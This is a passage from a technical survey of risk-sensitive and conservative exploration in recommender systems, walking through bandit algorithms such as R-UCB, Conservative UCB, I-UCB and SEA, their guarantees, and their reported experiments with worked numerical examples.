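Suppose the average click-through rate is 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a situation where the rate is 37%, users click more than usual, but R_clicks is still 1 − (0.37 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.7. If R_concept is 0.9, R_similar is 0.8 and the weights are equal, the total risk is 0.8. Bouneffouf set the actual weights in offline tests.

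The probability of exploration ε, which applies to each place in the list, is

ε = ε_max − R × (ε_max − ε_min)

Bouneffouf set the maximum probability of a random pick at 0.5 and the minimum at 0.1, so a risk of 0.8 gives 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18. In a list of ten documents, about two are then random, compared with five at zero risk and one at the highest risk. (The formula in the 2014 search paper multiplies R by 1 − ε_min instead, which is probably a misprint because the same numbers then give a probability of −0.22.) The risk score could also represent another hazard, such as infection in a crowded museum.

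The remaining picks are less cautious than they sound. R-UCB fills them with the document that has the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is its click-through rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:

clicks/showings + √(2 log t / showings), where t is the number of rounds so far

After 1,000 rounds, a document with 60 clicks in 100 showings has a click rate of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.37, for a score of 0.97. A document with one click in ten showings scores 0.10 + 1.18 = 1.28, so the system recommends it first. The risk score does not change the bonus. Even in a critical meeting, R-UCB can therefore rank a document with a poor record first because it has rarely been shown. A more cautious rule would reduce the bonus as risk rises, or subtract it.

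### What the tests of R-UCB measured

The evidence dates from 2013 and 2014. Bouneffouf worked with Nomalys, which makes a mobile application for professionals. A two-month diary study produced 356,738 entries describing situations and about 5.5 million records of clicks and reading time. Most situations with risk scores above 80% were in the office. Business lunches mainly scored between 60% and 80%, and situations at home between 40% and 60%. Under its formula, R-UCB would make 18% to 26% of its picks at random during a business lunch and 26% to 34% at home, a difference of about one document in a list of ten.

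In an offline replay of 100,000 stored cases, R-UCB reached about twice the click-through rate of a baseline recommender that only exploited. That baseline is weak. The next-best method, VDBE-UCB, which explores more where its estimates are still changing, reached about 1.5 times the baseline's rate. R-UCB's lead over the other methods was larger in riskier situations.

Bouneffouf then ran a live test with 3,000 users, randomly divided into three groups. Nobody received recommendations in the first week, and in the second week each group received them from a different algorithm. The third algorithm, EG-UCB, adjusts its exploration rate according to which rates have led to clicks.

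| Documents per user | R-UCB | VDBE-UCB | EG-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents opened in week 1, without recommendations | 17.1 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| New documents opened in week 2 | 29.0 | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| Of these, documents that the system had recommended first | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

R-UCB users opened 5.8 more new documents in the second week than VDBE-UCB users did. Only 1.6 of these were recommended documents, 0.8 reflected a difference between the groups that already existed in the first week, and users found the other 3.4 themselves. Bouneffouf believes exploration encouraged this wider browsing but did not test that explanation. Users in all groups spent about the same time on each document.

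These figures don't show that R-UCB upset fewer people, because nobody measured annoyance, lost time or harm in a meeting. The number of new documents users opened measures discovery. The test also compared the algorithms for only one week on one company's application. Bouneffouf chose the exploration limits of 0.1 and 0.5 because click-through dropped outside that range, not because users objected to more exploration.

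Using clicks to define risk causes a further problem. Bouneffouf reports that people click much less in high-risk situations, but this partly follows from the definition, since a low click-through rate raises the risk score. People may also click less because the recommendations are bad. In that case the system should explore more, but R-UCB explores less and may keep showing the same poor documents. Only the minimum exploration rate and the uncertainty bonus counteract this.

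Two related live tests each ran for 28 days with 3,500 users. In the search paper, an algorithm with the full risk score averaged 0.82 clicks on the top ten results per request. One that used only similarity to critical situations averaged 0.74, and one without exploration averaged 0.52. No group explored at a fixed rate, so the test cannot separate the benefit of adapting to risk from the benefit of exploring at all.

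*Freshness-Aware Thompson Sampling* (Bouneffouf, 2014) did include such a group. The system gave extra weight to documents that a user had not clicked for a long time, and reduced that weight in risky situations. Its precision score was 0.654, against 0.619 with the weight fixed at 0.5. But the adaptive weight could vary only between 0.05 and 0.5, so it was almost always lower than the fixed one. A lower fixed weight, perhaps 0.25, might have done equally well.

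Later researchers have adjusted exploration using other signals. Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, extend a method that switches between exploration and exploitation depending on how well the system meets a target reward. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, examined whether users differ in how much novelty they tolerate. They ran four standard recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. For each recommended list, they measured how evenly the items were spread over content categories and whether the list included the user's next choice. With matrix factorization on Last.fm, the share of lists that included the next choice fell steadily as variety increased. On MovieLens, it changed little for most recommenders.

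Ayiku and colleagues found that users with short histories stopped benefiting from variety at a lower level than other users did. If this is right, the users a system most needs to learn about are also the least tolerant of its experiments. But the method may partly explain the result. The study divided each user's recommendations into bands of increasing variety and looked for the first band in which the hit rate failed to rise. A user with no hits in the first two bands reaches that point immediately, which is more likely when there are few recommendations to count. The study also used fixed recommenders and past data, so it did not test whether a situation such as a meeting changes how much exploration a person accepts.

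### Learning how risky each item is

Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang (2022) point out in *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* that R-UCB is still designed to maximise average reward. The risk score changes only how often it explores. If everyone finds one document fairly useful, while most people love another but some find it useless, R-UCB favours the one with the higher mean, even in the most critical meeting. Farsang and colleagues instead built risk aversion into the goal.

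This makes learning harder because a risk-averse learner has to explore enough to learn about the whole distribution of rewards, whereas a system can estimate a mean with a running average. In the earlier example, four out of five observations of recommender X would look the same if its two unhappy users had a satisfaction of 0.7 instead of 0.1.

Farsang and colleagues solve this with a measure that a prediction model can learn directly. Ordinary regression finds the mean because the mean is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. Changing the penalty for errors changes what the model learns. Their measure, the *expectile*, is the prediction e that minimizes

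E[(1 − q)·max(0, L − e)² + q·max(0, e − L)²]

where L is the loss and q is at most 0.5. At q = 0.5 the two kinds of error count equally and e is the mean. At q = 0.2, the penalty for predicting too small a loss is four times as heavy as for predicting too large a one, so rare large losses pull the prediction upwards. (The paper calls this "Entropic Value at Risk", which is normally the name of a different measure.)

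X has a mean loss of 0.34, but its expectile at q = 0.2 is 0.55, which is 0.35 away from each of its possible losses, 0.2 and 0.9. The large loss pushes the prediction up four times as strongly as the small one pushes it down, but the small one occurs four times as often, so the two effects balance. Y's loss is always 0.4, so its expectile is 0.4 at any q. Y is the better choice at q = 0.2, and X becomes better once q exceeds about 0.38.

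CVaR does not work in this method, because no error penalty makes a model learn CVaR alone. Farsang and colleagues cite Johanna Ziegel's proof that expectiles are the only *coherent* risk measures that depend only on the distribution of losses and can be learned this way. A coherent measure meets a set of conditions from finance, one of which is that diversification must not increase risk.

The algorithm then works as follows for a limited number of possible actions:

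1. Observe the context and predict the expectile of the loss for every action.
2. Find the action with the lowest predicted risk.
3. Give every other action the probability 1/(K + 4θγ × gap), where K is the number of actions, θ is the smaller of q and 1 − q, γ is a tuning parameter and the gap is how much riskier the action appears than the best one.
4. Give the remaining probability to the best action, then choose at random with these probabilities.
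5. Observe the loss and update the model with the uneven penalty.

If X and Y are the only options, with q = 0.2 and γ = 100, the gap is 0.15 once the model has learned the risks. The algorithm picks X with probability 1/(2 + 80 × 0.15), or about 7%. If the gap were 0.5, the probability would be 2.4%. The algorithm therefore explores mostly actions that look almost as safe as the best one. At the start, however, the model may predict similar risks for every action, in which case the first users receive nearly random recommendations.

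### What the guarantee covers

For this algorithm, regret adds up the extra risk of each chosen action over the least risky one in the same context. Farsang and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than

(1/θ) × √(K × T × M)

apart from a constant factor, where T is the number of rounds and M is the total excess error of the prediction model. If the model comes from a fixed, finite set of candidates, M does not grow with T. Quadrupling the number of rounds then doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound per round. Contexts can arrive in any order, which matters for a recommender whose mix of users keeps changing. But the proof assumes that one of the candidate models predicts the risk of every action correctly.

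The guarantee becomes weaker as the algorithm becomes more cautious. M also grows in proportion to 1/θ, so lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the bound about 11 times larger (5 × √5). The bound is also ten times larger for a catalogue of 10,000 items than for one of 100. For very large sets of actions, Farsang and colleagues instead compare the algorithm with policies that must spread their choices over many actions.

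The guarantee is "conditional" because it measures risk within each context, so good results for one customer cannot make up for an unnecessary risk to another. Measuring risk this way also means that a loss the context predicts exactly is not a risk. Suppose the context reveals which users X will fail, and the system shows X to everyone. Each user's loss is certain, so the average conditional risk is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34, while the expectile over all users together is still 0.55.

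Farsang and colleagues state that, for coherent measures, average conditional risk is an upper limit on the risk over all contexts. X is a counterexample, because its average conditional risk is 0.34 and its risk over all contexts is 0.55. The regret bound does not depend on their statement, but a platform cannot treat it as a guarantee for its worst-served users. In this example the algorithm would still help those users, because it would learn to give them Y. If no available item suited them, it would not count their predictable dissatisfaction as extra risk.

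### Tests in pricing, inventory and software

Farsang and colleagues tested the method on pricing and inventory problems rather than recommendations. They say that contextual bandits are most common in recommendation, where the worst outcome is usually an annoyed user, and they chose problems with more at stake. In the pricing tests, the system set a house price or an insurance premium, and too high a price meant no sale. In the inventory tests, it used the weather and the date to choose how many bicycles to stock, and had to pay for any that nobody wanted. The table compares q = 0.5, which learns the average, with q = 0.2, using the midpoints of the reported ranges.

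| Test | Bad outcome | Frequency at q = 0.5 | Frequency at q = 0.2 | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, King County | No sale | 18% | 9% | −6% |
| House prices, Perth | No sale | 24% | 10% | −5% |
| Life insurance | No sale | 17% | 0.1% | −12% |
| Bicycles, Chicago | Unused stock | 80% | 50% | −42% |
| Bicycles, Washington DC | Unused stock | 81% | 69% | −21% |
| Bicycles, London | Unused stock | 71% | 43% | −26% |

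Farsang and colleagues conclude that controlling bad outcomes reduces average performance proportionally little. This is true of the pricing tests, but in Chicago and Washington, profit fell by a larger percentage than the frequency of unused stock did. Stocking fewer bicycles avoids waste but loses sales on busy days. A recommender that avoided every divisive item might face a similar problem, because those items can be some users' favourites.

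The last test used a Microsoft data-processing system in which software settings can speed up a query or slow it down. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 cut the average slowdown by more than half among the queries that got slower, while the overall improvement stayed almost the same. Values of q below 0.0001 were worse than other values on both measures. The follow-up, *Mitigating Tail Catastrophe in Steered Database Query Optimization with Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits*, covers the same application. Saux and Maillard (2023), in *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss*, studied a similar approach where risk is a linear function of the context.

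### The cost of learning about risk

Recent theory suggests that risk aversion need not slow learning much if the system already knows a lot about how rewards vary. In *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) study a learner that overweights rare outcomes relative to their probability, as people often do. If the spread of rewards around each mean is known, the regret bound grows at the same rate as an ordinary learner's. Having to learn that spread adds another term to the bound.

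In their four simulated tests with rare large losses, the algorithm that had to learn the spread had about 20 to 26 times the regret of one that received it in advance. In a test with rare large gains, it had nearly 2,000 times the regret. It still did better than a simpler method that relied on its best current estimate. New items on a recommendation platform are closer to the case where the spread must be learned, since nobody knows in advance how widely opinions about them will differ.

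Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, prove that a broad class of risk measures, including CVaR, can be optimized from logged data with an error that shrinks at the same rate as for the mean. But the constant factor can be much larger. For the same error in the estimated reward distribution, their upper bound on the error in CVaR over the worst 10% of cases is ten times the bound for the mean.

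Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply caution to epistemic uncertainty instead. Their contextual bandit keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the rewards and values each action by CVaR, its average reward under the least favourable of those models. This lowers the value of items with little data, whereas R-UCB gives them a bonus. The method still allows some exploration because it estimates CVaR from random draws of possible models. Wang and Zhou show, for the broader problem of reinforcement learning, that the difference between the cautious value and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. The method therefore suits a new item whose quality is unknown, but with enough data it stops being cautious even about an item that a fifth of users will always hate.

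A system could also combine the two main approaches by using a stricter risk measure when the user is in a meeting than when they are at home. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) provides some of the theory. It gives regret bounds for a learner that minimizes CVaR, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, when that share changes over time.

A recommender's goal could affect how often it suggests films that users dislike. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) used *MovieLens* data to test a system that decided whether to recommend a film. A recommendation scored the user's rating minus 3, so a five-star film earned 2 points and a one-star film lost 2, while recommending nothing scored 0. Choosing by expected score gave the best average, but it often led to recommending films that users rated 1 or 2. For example, that rule would recommend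 a film with a 60% chance of five stars and a 40% chance of one star, because its expected score is 0.4, while a cautious method would leave it out. The model was trained before the test, so the test did not measure how many bad recommendations a system would make while learning which films divide opinion.

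## Can a new recommender learn without falling below the old one?

The learning methods in the previous section favour safer choices, but none limits how much a platform can lose while the system is still learning which choices are safe. A platform with a working recommender can use it as the baseline for such a limit. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to try a bandit algorithm on its website. The company cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point, but ordinary bandit algorithms experiment most at the start.

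### A floor under the total reward

Let μ₀ be the baseline's expected reward per recommendation, and let μ(aₛ) be the expected reward of the item that the new system shows in round s. The *conservative constraint* is

Σ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t, summed over s = 1 to t, for every t

Here α is the share of the baseline's reward the platform is willing to lose. The constraint applies at every moment, so a large gain next month cannot make up for a breach today.

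Suppose users click on 5% of the baseline's recommendations and α is 0.1. Over 10,000 recommendations, the baseline would get 500 clicks on average, so the new system must get at least 450. If untested items get no credit, all 450 clicks have to come from baseline recommendations. That takes 9,000 recommendations, which leaves at most 1,000 for experiments. The experiments also have to be spread out, because each baseline recommendation adds 0.005 clicks to the allowance and each experiment uses up 0.045. The system can therefore run one experiment for every nine baseline recommendations.

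The allowance for experiments grows as evidence accumulates that they perform well. If the data show that the experimental items earn clicks at least 3% of the time, the limit rises from 1,000 experiments to 2,500. Once the items reliably earn clicks 4.5% of the time, the constraint no longer limits the number of experiments.

The constraint applies to expected clicks, so actual clicks can still fall below the floor by chance. Over the first 100 recommendations, the floor is 4.5 clicks, and even the baseline would get four or fewer about 44% of the time.

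### Propose an item, then check the total

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, *Conservative UCB*, favours items with a high upper confidence bound, as R-UCB does, but then checks whether the platform can afford them:

1. Use the results so far to calculate an upper and a lower limit for each item's expected reward. An item's lower limit is never less than zero.
2. Propose the item with the highest upper limit.
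3. Calculate a pessimistic total by adding the lower limits of all the experimental items shown so far, the lower limit of the proposed item, and μ₀ for each baseline recommendation.
4. If the total is at least (1 − α)·μ₀·t, show the proposed item. Otherwise, show the baseline's choice.

Suppose the system has made 4,500 baseline recommendations and shown untested items 500 times. Its pessimistic total is 225 clicks, but it needs 225.045 to run another experiment, so it shows the baseline's choice. Step 3 also applies the latest limits to past recommendations, so an experiment that added nothing to the total at first can add to it later.

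That can take a long time. With ten alternatives and a 1% chance that any of the limits is wrong, the simplest limits in the paper are so wide that an item with a 5% click rate needs about 30,000 showings before its lower limit rises above zero. Limits designed for clicks would be narrower, because these allow for much noisier rewards. But the assumption that untested items earn nothing describes the early stages fairly well.

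Conservative UCB learns about each item separately and compares everything with one fixed alternative. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to baselines that choose different items for different users. Their algorithm, CLUCB, predicts reward as a weighted sum of features of the user, the situation and the item. It doesn't know the true weights, so it keeps a set of plausible ones and works as follows:

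1. Find the item with the highest reward that any plausible set of weights predicts.
2. Find the plausible weights that give the lowest total for all experiments so far plus this item.
3. Add the known expected reward of the past baseline recommendations.
4. Show the item if the sum is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned by now. Otherwise, show the baseline's choice.
5. After an experiment, use the response to narrow the set of plausible weights.

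Because the items share weights, a click on one space adventure is evidence about other space adventures. CLUCB also applies a single worst-case set of weights to the total, which is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each item separately.

Both algorithms meet the constraint with high probability if their assumptions hold. They first assume that the baseline's reward is known, which is reasonable for a system that has run for years. Both papers also give versions that estimate this reward while learning, and the regret of these versions grows at the same rate.

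### Why caution adds to regret instead of multiplying it

A simpler approach, which Wu and colleagues call *BudgetFirst*, shows only the baseline's choices until the allowance covers everything an ordinary learner might lose over the whole planned period. If that loss is 500 clicks and each baseline recommendation adds 0.005 clicks to the allowance, this takes 100,000 recommendations. The possible loss grows with the square root of the period's length, so a period four times as long requires 200,000. In the worst case, BudgetFirst therefore multiplies ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 200 in this example.

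The regret of Conservative UCB over n recommendations, with K alternatives to the baseline, grows no faster than

√(K·n·L) + K·L/(α·μ₀)

apart from constant factors, where L is a logarithmic term that grows very slowly. The first part is the regret of an ordinary UCB algorithm, and the second is the price of caution. Kazerouni and colleagues' price does not grow with n at all.

Their proof explains why. An item with a high upper limit can disappoint only if the system is uncertain about it, and each disappointment reduces the uncertainty. Over m experiments, the total shortfall that the system has to allow for therefore grows roughly like c√m, where c depends on how hard the problem is. Meanwhile, the allowance from those experiments grows in proportion to m, at a rate of αμ₀ plus the gap Δ between the best choice and the baseline. The part that baseline recommendations have to cover is

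c√m − (αμ₀ + Δ)·m

This rises at first, reaches a maximum of c²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ)) and then falls. After that, the experiments pay for themselves.

Suppose c is 1 and the best item has a click rate of 6%, so Δ is 0.01. With α = 0.1, the uncovered shortfall peaks at about 17 clicks. Covering it takes about 3,300 baseline recommendations, each of which gives up 0.01 clicks, for a total price of 33 clicks. The price is the same whether the system runs for a month or ten years. With α = 0.05, the peak is 20 clicks, but each baseline recommendation now saves only half as much. Covering the shortfall takes 8,000 recommendations and costs 80 clicks. (Real values of c can be much larger.)

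In Conservative UCB's general bound, halving α doubles the extra regret caused by the constraint. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if it only has to meet the constraint at the end of the period. If rewards can change arbitrarily, the extra regret in their guarantee grows with 1/α², and they leave open whether a better method could avoid this.

The loss added by caution is fixed, but it can still be large over a short period. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the caution term in Conservative UCB's regret bound is larger than the ordinary learning term until the number of recommendations, n, reaches K/(αμ₀)². Here K is the number of alternatives, α is the fraction of the old recommender's reward that the new one may lose, and μ₀ is the old recommender's average reward. With ten alternatives and μ₀ = 0.05, the threshold is 400,000 recommendations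 at α = 0.1 and 1.6 million at α = 0.05.

Both papers tested their algorithms only in simulations. Kazerouni and colleagues used 100 artificial items, with the tenth best as the baseline, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each. CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. CLUCB's regret per round then approached the unconstrained algorithm's, and did so sooner when α was larger.

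### Checking the total less often

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found that most of the regret the constraint adds in practice comes from poor estimates of total reward. When they simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true total reward, its regret was almost the same as without the constraint. The normal version had much higher regret because it underestimated the reward from its experiments.

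CLUCB2 makes two changes. First, it adds up the rewards it actually received and subtracts a margin for luck, instead of adding up pessimistic predictions. Second, if the most promising item fails the check, it recommends the most promising item that passes, and uses the baseline only if none does. The tests used a version that treats items separately, on 70 artificial problems with ten items each. In the problem where the changes helped least, the new total alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%.

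Another experiment used Jester, a dataset of joke ratings. It included 40 jokes that 19,181 people had all rated, with each joke described by 35 numbers from matrix factorization. The algorithms had to learn the tastes of 100 randomly chosen users, starting from scratch for each one. The baseline always showed the tenth-best joke, and α was only 0.01. CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. But the test simulated 100,000 recommendations per person, with artificial noise added to the predicted ratings. A real new user might leave after 20 recommendations, when a method this cautious would have barely begun to experiment.

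Garcelon and colleagues also considered a manager who checks performance only every few days. The system can then fall below the floor between checks, as long as showing the baseline's choices until the next check would bring the total back up to the floor. In the earlier example, with a single check after 10,000 recommendations, the system can run all 1,000 experiments first. On Jester, they tried checks every 5,000, 10,000 and 12,000 recommendations, and regret moved closer to the unconstrained algorithm's as checks became rarer. Periodic checks suit a company that reports revenue weekly, but the poor recommendations go mostly to people who visit just after a check.

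### Mixing new and old items in one list

Even with constant checks, a limit on the total does not protect individual users. The system could use its 1,000 experiments to give 100 people a list of ten bad films each. Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, therefore constrain every list. It must be possible to pair the K items in a recommended list with those in the baseline list so that at most one recommended item is worse than its partner. They cite Schnabel and colleagues, who concluded that a little exploration in every list is better than a few lists of pure exploration.

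Their algorithm, I-UCB, works in rounds of K lists:

1. Calculate upper and lower limits for the appeal of every item.
2. Form a trial list from the items with the highest upper limits.
3. Improve the baseline list by replacing an item whenever another item's lower limit is above the old item's known appeal, or above its upper limit if its appeal is unknown.
4. Show K lists, each of which is the improved baseline list with one item replaced by one from the trial list.

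If K is 10, ten users each see one experimental film instead of one user seeing ten. Step 3 is essential because a system that always kept nine of the original films could never reach the best list.

Katariya and colleagues tested I-UCB on 200 popular films from MovieLens, counting a film as attractive to a user if the user had rated it. In one test, the baseline list contained the 11th to 20th most attractive films, and the goal was to find the top ten. In the other, each list had one film from each of ten genres, and the baseline used the second most attractive film in each genre. I-UCB always met the constraint. An unconstrained algorithm violated it more than 16,000 times in the first test and more than 158,000 times in the second, or about once in every three lists.

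For lists of K films, I-UCB needs K lists to test what an unconstrained algorithm can test in one, so its regret bound is larger by a factor of about K − 1, or nine for a list of ten. In both film tests, its regret was less than nine times that of the unconstrained algorithm. Allowing five experimental films per list would reduce the factor to five. The constraint limits how many films can be worse but not how much worse, so the one experimental film may be terrible. I-UCB also doesn't account for how a film's position and the other films in the list affect clicks.

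### Switching only when the logs support it

CLUCB also becomes slow with many features because it solves an optimization problem for every recommendation. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) found it impractical for their datasets. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, they proposed the *Safe Exploration Algorithm* (SEA), which tests whole ranking systems instead of single items. SEA starts by showing users the baseline's rankings and trains a new system on the logs. It also uses the logs to estimate each system's performance, with a margin of error. When the lower limit of the new system's estimate reaches the upper limit of the current system's, SEA switches to the new system. It then collects data on rankings that the baseline might never have shown and continues to improve.

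With the settings Jagerman and colleagues used, SEA has at least a 90% chance, at any given moment, of not switching to a worse system. This is weaker than a 90% guarantee for the whole run, but they saw no harmful switch in their experiments.

They tested SEA on three collections of search queries with known relevance grades, MSLR-WEB10K, Yahoo Webscope and Istella-s. The baseline was a ranking system trained on 0.1% of the data. Three kinds of simulated users chose what to click from the top ten results. "Perfect" users' clicks depended closely on relevance. Noisier users sometimes clicked on poor results, and nearly random users clicked on 40% of the irrelevant results they looked at and 60% of the best ones. The table compares SEA with online RankSVM, which learns from clicks without a safety check. It gives the average change in nDCG per query, relative to the baseline, over ten million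 queries.

| Dataset | Clicks | Online RankSVM | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | Perfect | +0.118 | +0.100 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | Noisier | +0.073 | +0.063 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | Nearly random | +0.085 | 0.000 |
| Yahoo Webscope | Perfect | +0.073 | +0.067 |
| Yahoo Webscope | Noisier | +0.064 | +0.063 |
| Yahoo Webscope | Nearly random | +0.040 | 0.000 |
| Istella-s | Perfect | +0.063 | +0.062 |
| Istella-s | Noisier | +0.056 | +0.058 |
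| Istella-s | Nearly random | −0.014 | 0.000 |

With perfect clicks, SEA gave up between 1% and 16% of the online learner's gain. With nearly random clicks, it never switched away from the baseline. This avoided a loss on Istella-s, where online RankSVM lost 0.068 per query over the first 10,000 queries and was still behind the baseline after ten million. But on the other two datasets, SEA missed a substantial improvement. An operator who sees only that SEA has not switched cannot tell whether it is avoiding a loss or missing an improvement.

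Jagerman and colleagues also tried switching whenever the new system's estimated performance was higher, with no margin of error. This version usually improved more than SEA with the two clearer kinds of clicks and never dropped noticeably below the baseline. On these datasets, SEA's formal guarantee therefore reduced quality somewhat without preventing any visible harm.

### Does caution give up the long-run value of exploration?

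These comparisons use a fixed set of items, but a real catalogue changes constantly, and a platform that rarely shows new items may never discover the next popular ones. If so, protecting today's clicks could leave users with a worse catalogue next year. Ordinary A/B tests are bad at detecting this because they split users into two groups but let both see the same items. When exploration in one group turns up a good video, the other group gets it too, without losing any clicks to exploration.

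Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* by splitting both the users and the videos on a short-video platform with billions of users, pairing, for example, 5% of the users with 5% of the videos. Only one group's recommender reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. They then counted the videos that became popular after the system stopped giving them special exposure. Over three months, exploration increased the number of videos with at least 10,000 positive interactions by 48%, and the number with at least 10 million by 54%. The difference grew over time, partly because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that found an audience.

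To find out whether a larger catalogue matters to users, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users in a separate four-week test. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks. Within the range they tested, the loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience.

Together, the two tests suggest that exploration is worthwhile in the long run, but the link between them is indirect. Hiding videos at random removes established favourites as well as obscure ones, so the loss may overstate what users would gain from extra new videos. Su and colleagues also note that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows. Splitting the catalogue may also give a misleading estimate of what exploration would do across all of it. In a two-month test reported in *The Price of Isolation* (2026), viewers who could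 see videos from only 10% of creators engaged less with new and little-known content than viewers who had access to 70%. The number of brief views hardly changed, but fewer people watched to the end.

In their third test, Su and colleagues compared a ranking system that explores with the existing one for six weeks, giving each 0.3% of traffic. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily. Both groups had the same catalogue and would have benefited from any good videos that exploration found, so the rise in satisfied users probably has another cause. Su and colleagues suggest that users found new interests and that people on this service like fresh content.

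Researchers at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, measured the long-run effect more directly. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a long-term comparison with users from whom the platform withheld fresh content. Exploration had short-term drawbacks, but its benefit to user retention was larger.

This evidence is a stronger objection to SEA, which may never switch, than to a constraint with a moderate α. At α = 0.1, a platform that makes a million recommendations a day can run 100,000 experiments a day even if it counts their reward as zero. But none of these live tests imposed a conservative constraint, so they do not show how much long-run value a platform would give up at a particular α.

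The choice of reward may matter as much as α. If the constraint counts only immediate clicks, it ignores whether a new show brings people back for months. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that uses early signs of engagement to predict how much time users will spend with a show over 60 days. In a live test with recently released shows, it shifted recommendations towards shows that later proved to have more lasting appeal. A conservative constraint could use such predictions for both the new system and the baseline, but the floor would be only as reliable as the predictions.

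## How can a recommender learn from past logs without trusting lucky results?

Conservative bandits limit what a live system can lose while it experiments. Many platforms instead train a new recommender on past logs, launch it and leave it unchanged until they retrain it. Researchers call this *off-policy learning*, because the new policy (the rule for choosing items) learns from data that a different policy, the *logging policy*, collected. The logs contain responses only to the items the logging policy showed, and it may have shown some of them just a few times.

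Suppose the logs show 2 clicks in 10 views of item X and 150 clicks in 1,000 views of item Y. (X and Y are now single items, not recommenders.) A system can rank the two by their average click rates, or by those rates minus or plus a margin for uncertainty. The table uses a margin of 1.64 standard errors, where the standard error of a click rate p after n views is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Ranking by | Item X | Item Y | First choice |
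|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20% | 15% | X |
| Average minus the margin | −1% | 13% | Y |
| Average plus the margin | 41% | 17% | X |

Ranking by the lower limit is called *pessimism*, while UCB algorithms are optimistic and rank by the upper limit. The simple margin is inaccurate for only ten views, which is why it gives X an impossible lower limit of −1%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, gives X a lower limit of about 7%, so the pessimistic choice is still Y.

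Luck matters more in a large catalogue. If 100 new items all have a true click rate of 10% and get ten views each, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them gets four or more clicks. A system that picks the highest average would then recommend an item that appears to have a click rate of at least 40%, although its true rate is 10%. *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (Jeunen and Goethals, 2022) connects this problem with the *Optimiser's Curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to perform worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

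The margin therefore has to grow with the number of items. With a margin of 1.64 standard errors, an item with four clicks in ten views has a lower limit of 15%, which still ranks it above Y. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) uses a margin of √(log(K/δ)/(2n)) for an item with n views among K items, where δ controls the chance of error. With 101 items and δ = 0.05, the lucky item's lower limit falls to −22% and Y's to 9%, so Y comes first again.

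### Why pessimism suits learning from logs

Suppose X's true click rate is 5%. A live optimistic system would recommend X, but after about 30 more views and about three lost clicks, X's upper limit would typically fall below Y's. A system that chose X from the logs and then recommended it a million times without an update would lose 100,000 clicks. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, which applied lower limits to ranked lists in 2022, gives the same reason for caution, which is that its offline learner has "only one shot".

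Pessimism also has a useful guarantee. Write L for an item's lower limit and μ for its true click rate. If all the limits hold, then

μ(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best) ≥ μ(best) − 2 × margin(best)

The most a pessimistic system can lose depends only on how well the logs cover the best item, even if the estimates for the other items are bad. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents this as a general lesson, and Wan and colleagues prove a similar result for CVaR and other risk measures. Y's margin in the table is 1.9 percentage points, so if Y is the best item, a pessimistic system loses at most 3.7 points.

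If X is the best item, the guarantee is very weak. An item with a true click rate of 30% has a 38% chance of getting two or fewer clicks in ten views. A pessimistic system would then choose Y and get half the clicks it would have got from X. It would also collect no new data on X, so the next training run might repeat the mistake. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this drawback of pessimistic policies, which avoid options with little data even if their true value is high.

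In the worst case, pessimism has no real advantage over optimism, even for a system that learns only from logs. Sentenac and colleagues cite proofs that both have a worst-case error close to the smallest possible. Pessimism does better when the logging policy already made mostly good choices. That is a reasonable assumption for an established platform but less so for a new one.

### Reweighting the logs

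To judge a new policy, a platform has to correct for the choices of the old one. Let π₀(a|c) be the probability that the logging policy shows item a in context c, and let π(a|c) be the same probability for the new policy. If μ(c, a) is the item's expected reward, the value of the new policy is

V(π) = E[Σ π(a|c)·μ(c, a)] = E[Σ π₀(a|c)·(π(a|c)/π₀(a|c))·μ(c, a)], summed over the items a

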